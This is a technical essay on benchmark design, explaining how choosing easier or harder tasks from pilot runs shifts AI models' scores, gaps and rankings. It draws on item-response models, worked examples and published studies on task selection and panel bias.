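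Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but note that the remaining runs are spread across easy, medium and hard tasks (459, 742 and 593 runs). The agents also failed 66% of these runs, so this is not an easy set. But a range of difficulty among the 89 tasks doesn't show that they resemble the other 151. The exclusions are reasonable for annotating complete records of failures, which was the study's purpose. Using the 89 tasks to estimate success on all 240 would be much riskier.

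Zhu and colleagues set their rules for missing runs before collecting any runs. A run that exhausts its budget counts as a failure. If the infrastructure breaks down, they repeat the run once with the same seed and keep both records. If the repeat also gives no result, they report the score twice, first counting the run as a failure and then as a success. None of the 1,080 runs needed this last step.

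If a model has 40 successes, 45 failures and 15 missing runs, its solve rate is 47% on completed runs but could be anywhere from 40% to 55% on all 100 planned runs. If another model scores 50% with no missing runs, which model ranks higher depends on how those 15 runs would have turned out.

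## How an easier set changes scores, gaps and rankings

An easier mix of tasks changes the scores even when the pilot results contain no random error. To isolate this composition effect, suppose the designer knows every model's true solve rate on every task.

### One difference in ability, several differences in score

A standard model from test theory gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty:

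`P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))`

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time, and each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The table compares a model of ability 0 with one of ability 1. The last column gives the number of runs each model needs for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

| Task difficulty | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Gap | Runs needed per model |
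|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 290 |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 54 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 34 |
| −2 | 88% | 95% | 7 points | 117 |

The models' abilities are the same in every row. Replacing tasks of difficulty 2 with versions of difficulty 0 raises both scores and widens the gap from 15 points to 23. Easing the tasks further, to −2, raises both scores again but narrows the gap to 7. Ratios also change. At difficulty 2, the stronger model succeeds more than twice as often as the weaker one. At −2, it succeeds only 8% more often, but it fails less than half as often.

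Scores from different mixes also aren't comparable. If half the tasks have difficulty 2 and half have difficulty 0, the two models score 31% and 50%. Dropping the harder half raises these scores to 50% and 73%, so the weaker model now has the stronger one's earlier score.

The choice of tasks also affects how fast models seem to improve. Suppose four successive models have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. They score 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% on tasks of difficulty 2, and 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on tasks of difficulty 0. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but progress seems to speed up at first on the hard tasks and slow down on the easy ones.

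Tasks of medium difficulty separate models best because, as noted earlier, the information in one run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The formula above shows where this comes from. The solve rate rises with ability at a slope of p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single run, and the information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

`[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)`

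The value of p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It is still 0.21 at 30% and 70%, and falls to half its maximum at about 15% and 85%. In the table, tasks of difficulty −2 need more runs than tasks of difficulty 2 because their difficulty is further from the two models' abilities, not because easy tasks are worse in general.

Under this single-ability model, dropping tasks can't change the true ranking of AI systems, because the system with more ability has a higher solve rate on every task. The ranking can reverse only if different tasks are hard for different systems, which the single-ability assumption rules out.

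### How well rankings survive on agent benchmarks

Ndzomga proposed keeping tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70% of the time, and used existing results from eight benchmarks to test how well this kind of selection preserves rankings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 101 agents had attempted 89 command-line tasks five times each. The other seven benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardized set of agent evaluations, and had 13 to 38 agents each, mostly with one attempt per task.

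In each test, Ndzomga set some agents aside, chose tasks using the other agents' results, and checked how well scores on those tasks reproduced the ranking from the full benchmark. In the harder tests, the agents set aside either used a scaffold that none of the others used or had joined the leaderboard later. All the selection methods chose the same number of tasks.

| Tasks chosen | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
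|---|---|
| Solve rate of 30 to 70% | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Spread evenly over levels of difficulty | 0.875 |
| Best at predicting earlier agents' scores | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The hardest tasks did worst because almost every agent failed them. They also predicted full scores far less accurately than giving every agent the average score would have.

The strong result for the easiest tasks is limited evidence in favor of easy sets. Most of these benchmarks contain many hard tasks and few easy ones, so the "easiest" tasks include many of medium difficulty. On four of the eight benchmarks, choosing the easiest tasks and choosing medium tasks produced identical or nearly identical sets. On USACO, a collection of competitive programming problems, the two sets overlapped by only 14%, and the medium tasks had a rank correlation 0.078 higher than the easiest tasks.

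Medium tasks had little or no advantage over random ones on some benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, both had an average rank correlation of 0.98. But on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, medium tasks averaged 0.90 and random ones 0.78, and the worst random draw fell to 0.59. Only about 14 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard were in the medium band, so each random draw was small too.

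All these correlations are somewhat inflated, because the chosen tasks also count towards the full score and leaderboards include agents of very different strength. When Ndzomga set aside whole scaffolds, even the best method for each benchmark put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order. Many of these pairs probably had similar scores.

Rankings change less than scores because raising every agent's score by a similar amount doesn't change their order. Ndzomga therefore advises reporting only rankings from the smaller set. Anyone who needs an absolute score should report a predicted score for the full benchmark, with a confidence interval, instead of the raw score on the chosen tasks.

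*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) measured the error from using an agent's score on medium-difficulty tasks as an estimate of its full score. The study selected one fifth of the tasks on each of ten agent benchmarks, choosing those whose solve rates among other agents were closest to 50%. The median error ranged from 5 to 31 percentage points across the benchmarks, compared with 3 to 11 points for random samples of the same size. The medium-difficulty tasks gave the better estimate on only two benchmarks.

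Choosing medium-difficulty tasks pulls scores towards 50%, so the direction of the error depends on how hard the benchmark is. On SWE-bench Verified, the median agent fails 27% of all tasks but about 40 of the 100 medium ones, so the medium tasks make it look worse than it is. On CORE-Bench Hard, which is mostly unsolved, the median agent fails 77% of all tasks but only four of the nine medium ones, so the medium tasks make it look much better than it is.

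### How many tasks a decision needs

Even a representative selection may contain too few tasks to show which of two agents is better. Wei-Jung Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed evaluations as if only some of the tasks had been run. For each pair of agents, a decision rule used the results revealed so far to classify one agent as better, classify it as not better, or leave the comparison unresolved.

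Huang counted a share of the tasks as enough if it met all of these targets:

- The rule wrongly declared an agent better in at most 5% of the cases where it wasn't, and missed a better agent in at most 5% of the cases where there was one.
- It reached a conclusion before seeing the required mix of tasks in at most 5% of all cases.
- It left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved.

AppWorld, in which agents operate everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks to meet the targets. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, also a set of software repairs, still missed the targets at 95%.

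These shares depend heavily on the rules. On SWE-bench Verified, about 70% of the pairs differ by more than 10 points on the full benchmark, but 94% of comparisons were still unresolved after a quarter of the tasks. No comparison could be resolved until every code repository had roughly its proportional number of tasks, which probably caused much of the delay. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough when each repository was allowed to fall one task short. Asking the less demanding question of whether an agent led by more than 10 points, instead of whether it led at all, reduced the share to 35%.

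Huang's test of running the cheapest tasks first shows the risk of ignoring the mix of domains. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% as much as a full evaluation, but it never contained the required number of tasks from every domain. In four of the five comparisons where one agent led by more than 5 points on the full benchmark, the cheap tasks led to the opposite conclusion. A designer who keeps only easy tasks can likewise lose most of a domain without noticing.

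### How an excluded part can reverse a ranking

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a simple formula for the effect of exclusion. Suppose the designer excludes a share W of the tasks in the target population. A model's score on all the tasks is the average of its scores on the kept and excluded parts, weighted by 1 − W and W. Subtracting one model's score from another's gives:

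`target gap = (1 − W) × gap on kept tasks + W × gap on excluded tasks`

For example, suppose a designer keeps 40 of 100 tasks, and two models have these solve rates:

| Tasks | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kept | 80% | 74% | +6 points |
| 60 excluded | 10% | 18% | −8 points |
| All 100 | 38% | 40.4% | −2.4 points |

Model A leads on the benchmark, but model B solves more of the tasks the benchmark is supposed to represent. This reversal isn't due to chance, and more runs on the 40 kept tasks would only make A's lead on them more certain.

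Li also derives how much the gap has to change between the kept and excluded tasks for the ranking to reverse:

`break-even change = |gap on kept tasks| / W`

In the example, the threshold is 6/0.6, or 10 points. The gap changes by 14 points, from +6 on the kept tasks to −8 on the excluded tasks, so the ranking reverses. Because the threshold applies to the change in the gap, B's lead on the excluded tasks only has to exceed 4 points.

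The more tasks the designer excludes, the smaller the lead B needs on them. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, so W is 0.87. An agent that leads by 3 points on Lite would be behind on the full SWE-bench if its rival led by half a point on the excluded tasks. If a designer excludes more than half of the target population and knows nothing about how models do on the excluded tasks, no lead on the benchmark can show which model is better overall.

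A designer with pilot results usually knows something about the excluded tasks. If B solves at most 4% of them, it can't lead by more than 4 points there, so it can't overtake A. Tasks that almost every model fails are therefore unlikely to reverse a ranking today. Counting them would still shrink the lead. If both models failed all 60 excluded tasks, A's 6-point lead on the benchmark would be a 2.4-point lead overall. As models improve, they may start to differ on those tasks, which would make a reversal possible.

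The formula assumes that the kept tasks belong to the target population. If the designer wants to know about the hard versions but tests only easy ones, the target gap is the gap on the hard versions alone.

Li found an actual reversal in rankings on WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict missing links in a network of word meanings. The benchmark leaves out 63% of the relevant meanings in its source, the WordNet database, so Li could restore them as possible answers. Models were scored on the probability that they rank the right answer above a random wrong one. With the original set of answers, the model DistMult led ConvE by 0.57 points. After Li restored the missing answers, ConvE led by 1.04 points.

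This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and DistMult kept its lead under another common metric. The reversal also disappeared when Li reweighted the restored meanings to have as many links, on average, as the original ones. Whether the ranking reversed therefore depended on what the benchmark was meant to measure.

### Rankings on published subsets

Li also compared three published subsets of coding benchmarks with the larger sets they came from, counting the pairs of systems whose order differed between the subset and the larger set. The last column gives the range of counts for random subsets of the same size, leaving out the most extreme 5%.

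| Subset | Tasks kept | Basis for selection | Pairs in a different order | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 of 2,294 | Scope of the task | 4 of 276 | 1 to 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 1,699 | Human review of validity | 2 of 276 | 0 to 6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 of 1,140 | Difficulty for models | 935 of 11,628 | 615 to 975 |

Scores and gaps changed, but each subset reordered no more pairs than random selection would. After adjusting for the number of pairs compared, Li could not confirm any reversals. Some may have gone undetected, because confidence intervals that must hold for hundreds or thousands of pairs at once are wide.

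These subsets suggest that shrinking a coding benchmark seldom reorders models much more than chance would. But none of them replaces a task with an easier version of itself, and one selects harder tasks, so they provide no evidence about what happens when a designer adds hints or reduces the inputs.

Selection can scramble the order of models that it pushes to the floor. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU, retained 6,580 of the original 14,042 questions after a filter based on models' answers and a later review. Among 75 models, Li found that 261 of 2,775 pairs were in a different order on the retained questions, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets. Most of the extra changes involved models that scored about 25% on those questions, which is what guessing would give. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within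 the range for random subsets. (Filtering with models can also lower the scores of the models that did the filtering, which is a separate effect.)

Models with close scores are the most likely to swap places. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), Zheng and Yang rebuilt five benchmarks from the questions that least favoured one model family over others of equal ability. The overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of the five benchmarks, nearly tied models changed order more often than on matched random subsets. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the mix of subjects in sets of 1,000 questions and also found that some pairs of models changed order even when the broad ranking held.

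A wider gap on the selected tasks doesn't necessarily make a close comparison more certain. Suppose one agent solves five more of 500 tasks than another, and both always solve the same 300 and always fail another 100. Dropping those 400 tasks widens the gap from 1 percentage point to 5, but also multiplies the standard error by five. Fengshuo Liu and colleagues, whose work Li describes, rescored the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified using only tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The scores spread out, but statistical tests still couldn't distinguish any entry from those ranked next to it.

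### Running models on discarded tasks

Running models on a sample of the discarded tasks is the most direct way to find out what the selection changed. Li recommends this when nobody has measured the excluded part, and notes that the break-even change shows how large a shift the sample has to rule out.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGORA*, ran such a check on a benchmark of questions about large collections of workplace documents. To select for difficulty, they had discarded any task that all three models on a panel solved. They then gave a random sample of 102 discarded tasks to the two strongest models outside the panel.

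| Tasks | Gemini-3.1-Pro | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 362 kept | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| 102 sampled from the discarded tasks | 92.2% | 95.1% |

The discarded tasks were easy for strong models in general, not just for the panel. The results also show how much these models' published scores would rise if the discarded tasks were included.

GLM-5.1 leads on the discarded tasks, reversing the order of the two models, but only by three tasks out of 102, which could easily be chance. By Li's formula, it would lead overall if the filter had removed more than about 76% of the tasks. An overall estimate would also have to weight the professional domains by their true sizes, because Guo and colleagues sampled up to 24 tasks from each domain regardless of how many the filter had removed there.

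For an easy set, the equivalent check is to run models on discarded hard tasks. Suppose the example with models A and B had 1,000 candidate tasks instead of 100, with the same solve rates, and each model attempted 100 of the 600 discarded tasks once. The estimate of A's score on all the candidates would average 38%, with a sampling standard error of about 1.8 points. That is precise enough to show that A's 80% on the benchmark is far above its overall score. But the estimated gap between the models would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, larger than B's true lead of 2.4, so a sample of this size probably can't settle a ranking this close.

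The designer should audit the sampled tasks first, since some may be broken. After Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, agents solved several that no agent had solved before, and no unsolved tasks remained.

### Why reweighting is not enough

A designer might hope to avoid these extra runs by reweighting the results from the kept tasks. Suppose the target population is half short tasks and half long ones, but the designer kept 80 short tasks and 20 long ones. A model that solves 90% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones scores 80% on this set. Weighting the two kinds equally lowers the score to 65%, which corrects for the shortage of long tasks.

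If the designer kept no long tasks, the model scores 90%, and no set of weights can correct that. Reweighting uses each kept task to represent similar tasks that are missing, so a task with a one-in-five chance of selection can represent five. But when a rule is certain to exclude a kind of task, no kept task can represent it, and, as Li points out, reweighting cannot correct for its absence.

Reweighting can also fail when some long tasks remain, because a pilot tends to keep the easier ones. If the model solves 40% of the long tasks that were kept but only 15% of all long tasks, reweighting gives an overall score of 65% when the true score is 52.5%.

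Another approach is to predict a new agent's full score from its results on the chosen tasks. Ndzomga fitted a regression to earlier agents that had attempted every task, then applied it to new ones. This assumes that results on the chosen tasks relate to full scores in the same way for new agents. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, R² averaged only 0.65 when the new agents used a scaffold that no earlier agent had used. The regression would probably underestimate a model like B in the reversal example, whose advantage lies in the tasks the designer discarded.

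## How the models used in the pilot affect their own scores

When a designer uses pilot results to choose benchmark tasks, the chosen set depends on which models were in the pilot. A model in the pilot can therefore score higher or lower than an equally good model that wasn't. Li proves the direction of this effect for one common kind of selection rule.

### One vote on a four-model panel

Suppose models A, B, C and D form the panel and each attempts every task once. The designer wants hard tasks, so they drop any task that two or more panel models solve. Model E isn't on the panel but could have taken A's place.

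| Task | Successes among B, C and D | A | E | Total with A on the panel | Total with E instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | solved | solved | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | failed | failed | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | failed | solved | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | solved | failed | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | solved | solved | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | failed | failed | 3 | 3 |

A and E each solve three of the six tasks. With A on the panel, the designer keeps tasks 1, 2 and 3, of which A solves one and E solves two. With E on the panel instead, the designer keeps tasks 1, 2 and 4, of which A solves two and E solves one, so in both cases the model on the panel scores lower than the other.

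The choice between A and E affects only tasks 3 and 4. Exactly one of the other three members solved each of these tasks, so the fourth member's result determines whether the task stays in the set. With A as the fourth member, task 3 stays because A failed it, and task 4 is removed because A solved it.

To see that this always happens, let n be the number of tasks kept with A voting. Let a be the number kept only if A votes, and b the number kept only if the outsider votes. A failed all of the first group and solved all of the second. If A's score is s when it votes and s′ when the outsider does, then s′(n − a + b) = ns + b, which gives:

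`s′ − s = [a × s′ + b × (1 − s′)] / n`

Neither term can be negative, so A's own vote can't raise its score, whatever the panel, threshold or pool of tasks. In the example, the difference is (2/3 + 1/3)/3, or one third.

A designer who wants easier tasks reverses the rule and keeps the tasks that at least two members solve. With A on the panel, these are tasks 4, 5 and 6, of which A solves two and E one. With E instead, they are tasks 3, 5 and 6, and E solves two. A's successes now bring tasks in and its failures keep them out, so the formula becomes:

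`s − s′ = [a × (1 − s′) + b × s′] / n`

Under this rule, a pilot model's vote can't lower its own score. This follows from Li's identity when success and failure are swapped, but Li proved and measured the effect only for selecting harder tasks.

Both results assume that each model contributes one pass-or-fail result per task, and that the designer uses the same results to select tasks and to score the models. If the designer pools several runs per model, the guarantee can fail. For example, a task might enter the easy set because A solved it in one of two runs, which would lower A's score if A solved every other task in the set both times.

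### What fresh runs change

Fresh runs remove the part of a pilot model's advantage that came from luck, but the model may still have an advantage because its successes helped select tasks it is good at. Suppose model A's true solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on the tasks where its vote decides. On the tasks that A's successes bring into an easy set, A scores 100% in the voting runs and averages 67% on fresh ones. If model E is equally able on average but its strengths are unrelated to A's, E averages 50% on those tasks, and A keeps a 17-point advantage there. If E finds the same tasks easy and hard as A does, it also averages 67%, so A has no advantage.

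The effect can even change direction. Suppose A has a true solve rate of 60% on half of the deciding tasks and 40% on the other half, while E always solves the first half and never the second. If A votes, its fresh runs succeed 52% of the time on the tasks that get in. If E votes, they succeed 60% of the time, because E's votes let in only the first half, while A's also let in some of the second. When scores come from fresh runs, the direction of the effect therefore has to be measured.

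### Measured losses on hard sets

Li measured the effect by building thousands of hypothetical panels from stored results on two benchmarks. The first was BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks whose hard subset keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved. The second was MMLU, filtered by the rule used for MMLU-Pro, which removed questions that more than half of the panel answered correctly. Li then measured how much higher a panel member scored when an outside model replaced it than when the same outside model replaced a different member.

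| Benchmark | Panel size | Loss from a member's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8 | 4.07 points |
| BigCodeBench | 96 | 0.39 points |
| MMLU | 8 | 6.48 points |
| MMLU | 64 | 1.03 points |

Doubling the panel roughly halved the loss on BigCodeBench, but the loss fell more slowly on MMLU. With a panel of only four models, the loss was between 8 and 9.5 points on BigCodeBench and almost 10 on MMLU. Pilots for expensive agent tasks commonly use two or three models, fewer than in any panel Li tested, and each model's vote probably matters even more in these pilots.

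Part of the loss remained when members were scored on different outputs from those used to vote. BigCodeBench has two prompt formats, one with a detailed description of the function to write and one with a shorter instruction. When eight-member panels voted using results from the detailed format, members lost 4.05 points on those results and 1.24 on the short format. Across panel sizes, about a third of the loss carried over to the short format. This is the closest evidence on how much of the loss would remain in fresh runs, but more might remain if the prompt stayed the same, since changing the prompt can also change which tasks a model finds hard.

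Li also examined a real panel, the eight models used to filter questions for MMLU-Pro. Archived MMLU results exist for five of them, though not from the runs used in the filtering. Compared with outside systems of similar overall accuracy, the five did 1.68 points worse on the retained questions than on the full set. The effect ranged from a 5.36-point loss for Llama-2-13b to a gain of about a point for Yi-6B. People also reviewed the questions after the models filtered them, so the panel may not account for the whole difference.

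These results have important limits. Li had one archived run per model, task and format. Li also drew the panels at random, whereas designers pick theirs deliberately. Both benchmarks ask for a single answer or piece of code rather than a long series of actions. All the measurements were made on hard sets, so they don't show how many points a panel member would gain on an easy one.

### Models related to the panel

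A model can lose points because other models from its family voted on which tasks to use. For each of seven model families in the BigCodeBench results, Li compared two kinds of eight-model panel. One included four models from the family. The other kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from other families. Votes were based on results from the detailed prompts, and scores on results from the short ones. Models in the family that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower on the set chosen by the panel with four family members, relative to similar models from unaffected families.

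The effect was below one point, which Li had decided in advance to call small. It was clear in six of the seven families. But real panels can be just as concentrated in one family. Four of the eight votes on the MMLU-Pro panel came from Llama-2 models. When Li compared systems on the retained questions and on all questions, 36 pairs clearly reversed their order. In every pair, the system that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

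Earlier work found larger effects with a single filter model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four sets of language questions with each of 18 models in turn. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, dropped the questions these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. They then scored separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

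Stronger filters generally left harder questions. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Some of that change was probably noise, because the scores were bunched just above chance.

Scored models that shared a pretrained base with the filter did worst. They usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The weakest models were an exception because they had little or no room to fall. Phang and colleagues had trained the scored copies separately, so the extra loss came from the shared base and not from scoring the same outputs twice.

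### A check on questions that models answered well

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. The researchers kept a candidate question only if at least two of five models refused it, which left 1,935 of 3,350. Refusal counts as success, so this rule resembles choosing easy tasks and might favour the five models used to apply it. The researchers checked for this effect. After selecting the questions, they turned them into longer conversations and scored each model's answers for safety from 1 to 10.

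Liu and colleagues found no sign that filtering the questions favoured the models that did it. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered questions and appeared in the ranking, scored 9.06, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1, which had not helped filter them.

One overlapping model is very little evidence of how the filter affects scores. Opus 4.1 may be safer than Sonnet 4, in which case it could stay ahead even if the filter had raised Sonnet 4's score. The third Claude model in the comparison, 3.5 Haiku, scored about 8.0, so Sonnet 4 finished between two Claude models that weren't used in the filter. That result is compatible with a small boost, a small loss or no effect.

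The comparison between families is also inconclusive. Fifteen models from the five filtering families averaged about 7.3, and three models from other families averaged 6.2. A rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models it could easily miss one. A bootstrap interval for the gap ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points. Liu and colleagues note that without the Claude and GPT families, the eight models left from the filtering families average slightly less than the three outside models. But removing the two best families after seeing the scores would lower the average whether or not the filter had favoured any models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weak and that the filtering and ranked models share a lineage.

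A better test would score Sonnet 4 and similar models from outside the pilot on both the kept and the rejected questions. If the filter favoured Sonnet 4, it would do better relative to the outside models on the kept questions than on the rejected ones. Guo and colleagues ran part of this test by giving two outside models a sample of the tasks that all three of their panel models had solved, and both solved more than 90% of them. Because a panel model can't score above 100% on those tasks, it can't be more than about 5 to 8 points ahead of these outside models, sampling error aside. Running the panel models on the same tasks again would show how much of that gap is luck.

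### Choosing tasks that one model has solved

If the pilot uses only one model, that model's results decide whether each task is kept. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that for any model that makes errors, a benchmark could be built entirely from those errors. Similarly, keeping only the tasks a model solved would give it a pilot score of 100% on the resulting benchmark.

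Suppose there are 100 tasks. Models A, B and C always solve the same 40, and each always solves another 20 that the other two can't, so all three score 60%.

| Tasks kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Those A solved | 60 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Those A or B solved | 80 | 75% | 75% | 50% |

New runs wouldn't change any of these figures, because they don't depend on chance. Adding B to the panel makes the comparison between A and B fair, but C still scores 25 points below both despite being equally capable.

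Selecting tasks that one model fails has the opposite effect, lowering that model's score relative to other models' scores. Bowman and Dahl warn that a new model can then lead by making different errors rather than fewer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same questions right with the question hidden. Some of that gap probably reflects GPT-5.6's greater ability, but the filter clearly hadn't prevented models in general from answering from the options alone.

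Mahmud and colleagues selected easier tasks by choosing ones that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved, then ranked it among four models. They measured new baselines to correct for lucky passes during selection, but the tasks may still suit Claude. A higher baseline also leaves a score more room to fall, so the selection could make Claude look less robust to rewritten code than the other models. Selection can't fully explain Claude's results, though, because on the SWE-bench Pro tasks Claude had the largest loss in the study with one scaffold and the smallest of the four models with the other. The safest reading is that the study shows losses on tasks Claude can solve, while small differences between Claude and the other models remain doubtful.

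Pilot models can also influence a benchmark through the hints its designer writes. In the invented benchmark, the designer switches all ten tasks to their easy versions at once, so no model's result decides which version of an individual task is used. But if the designer wrote the hints after reading one model's failed runs, the hints may help that model most, as may have happened with Ahmed and Khalil's lamp-making hint. Li's identity doesn't cover this influence.

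### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to leave the models used to choose the tasks out of the ranking. Liu and colleagues left out the two models that graded answers, but they ranked Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped filter the questions. The models most useful in a pilot are often the ones people most want to see ranked. Older models can replace them in the pilot, but different tasks may be easy for those models. Even when the pilot models are left out of the ranking, the choice of tasks may still raise or lower the scores of related models, and of unrelated models with similar strengths. JafariRaviz and colleagues calibrated their tasks with simple search algorithms instead of models, which is possible only when such algorithms can do the tasks.

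Adding more families to the panel makes each vote less decisive. A larger panel doesn't necessarily help, because it may contain more related models, whose votes tend to agree. In Li's experiments, the part of a member's loss that came from relatives on the panel didn't shrink steadily as panels grew, and on MMLU it stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points. When votes were spread across more families, those that gained a seat lost at most 0.26 points on average, which was less than the reduction in loss for the family that had held several seats. Li didn't test whether a more varied panel produces a more accurate ranking. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several different filter models, but note that this would cost much more. For agent tasks, each extra model adds a full round of pilot runs.

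Designers can report panel members separately even after the benchmark is finished. Li recommends naming the panel members and their families, stating the selection rule and how it treats ties, and saying whether the scored outputs were the same ones used to select tasks. Readers can then compare panel members with each other and models outside the panel with each other. Comparisons between the two groups remain uneven, but knowing the direction of the bias can help readers interpret them. If E beats A on an easy set that A helped choose, E would have led by at least as much had it replaced A on the panel, provided that the scored runs are the ones used to select tasks. A lead for A is weaker evidence, since it might disappear if E replaced A on the panel.

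With enough models, designers can use half of them to choose tasks and score the other half, then swap. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang divided models by owner (the person or organisation that published them), so no model's score depended on questions that its owner's models had helped choose. They also weighted the chosen questions to preserve the original balance of subjects and difficulty.

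This removes a model's own influence on which tasks are chosen, but it doesn't make close rankings stable. On the four benchmarks where Zheng and Yang found extra reversals, they looked at pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other. Between 31% and 47% of these pairs changed order, compared with 11% to 25% on random task sets of the same size and balance. Related models can also have different owners, and Li notes that nobody knows how much the panel still influences scores through those models.

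Splitting the models also produces two sets of tasks, so scores from different halves aren't directly comparable, and a public leaderboard needs a single set. Zheng and Yang had between 204 and 673 models to rank on each benchmark. A designer with six models would choose tasks using three and rank the other three, and with two models, each half would have only one model and nothing to rank. For a small pilot, it is usually better to use models from different families that won't appear in the ranking. If they have to appear, the designer should score them on new runs and label them as pilot models.
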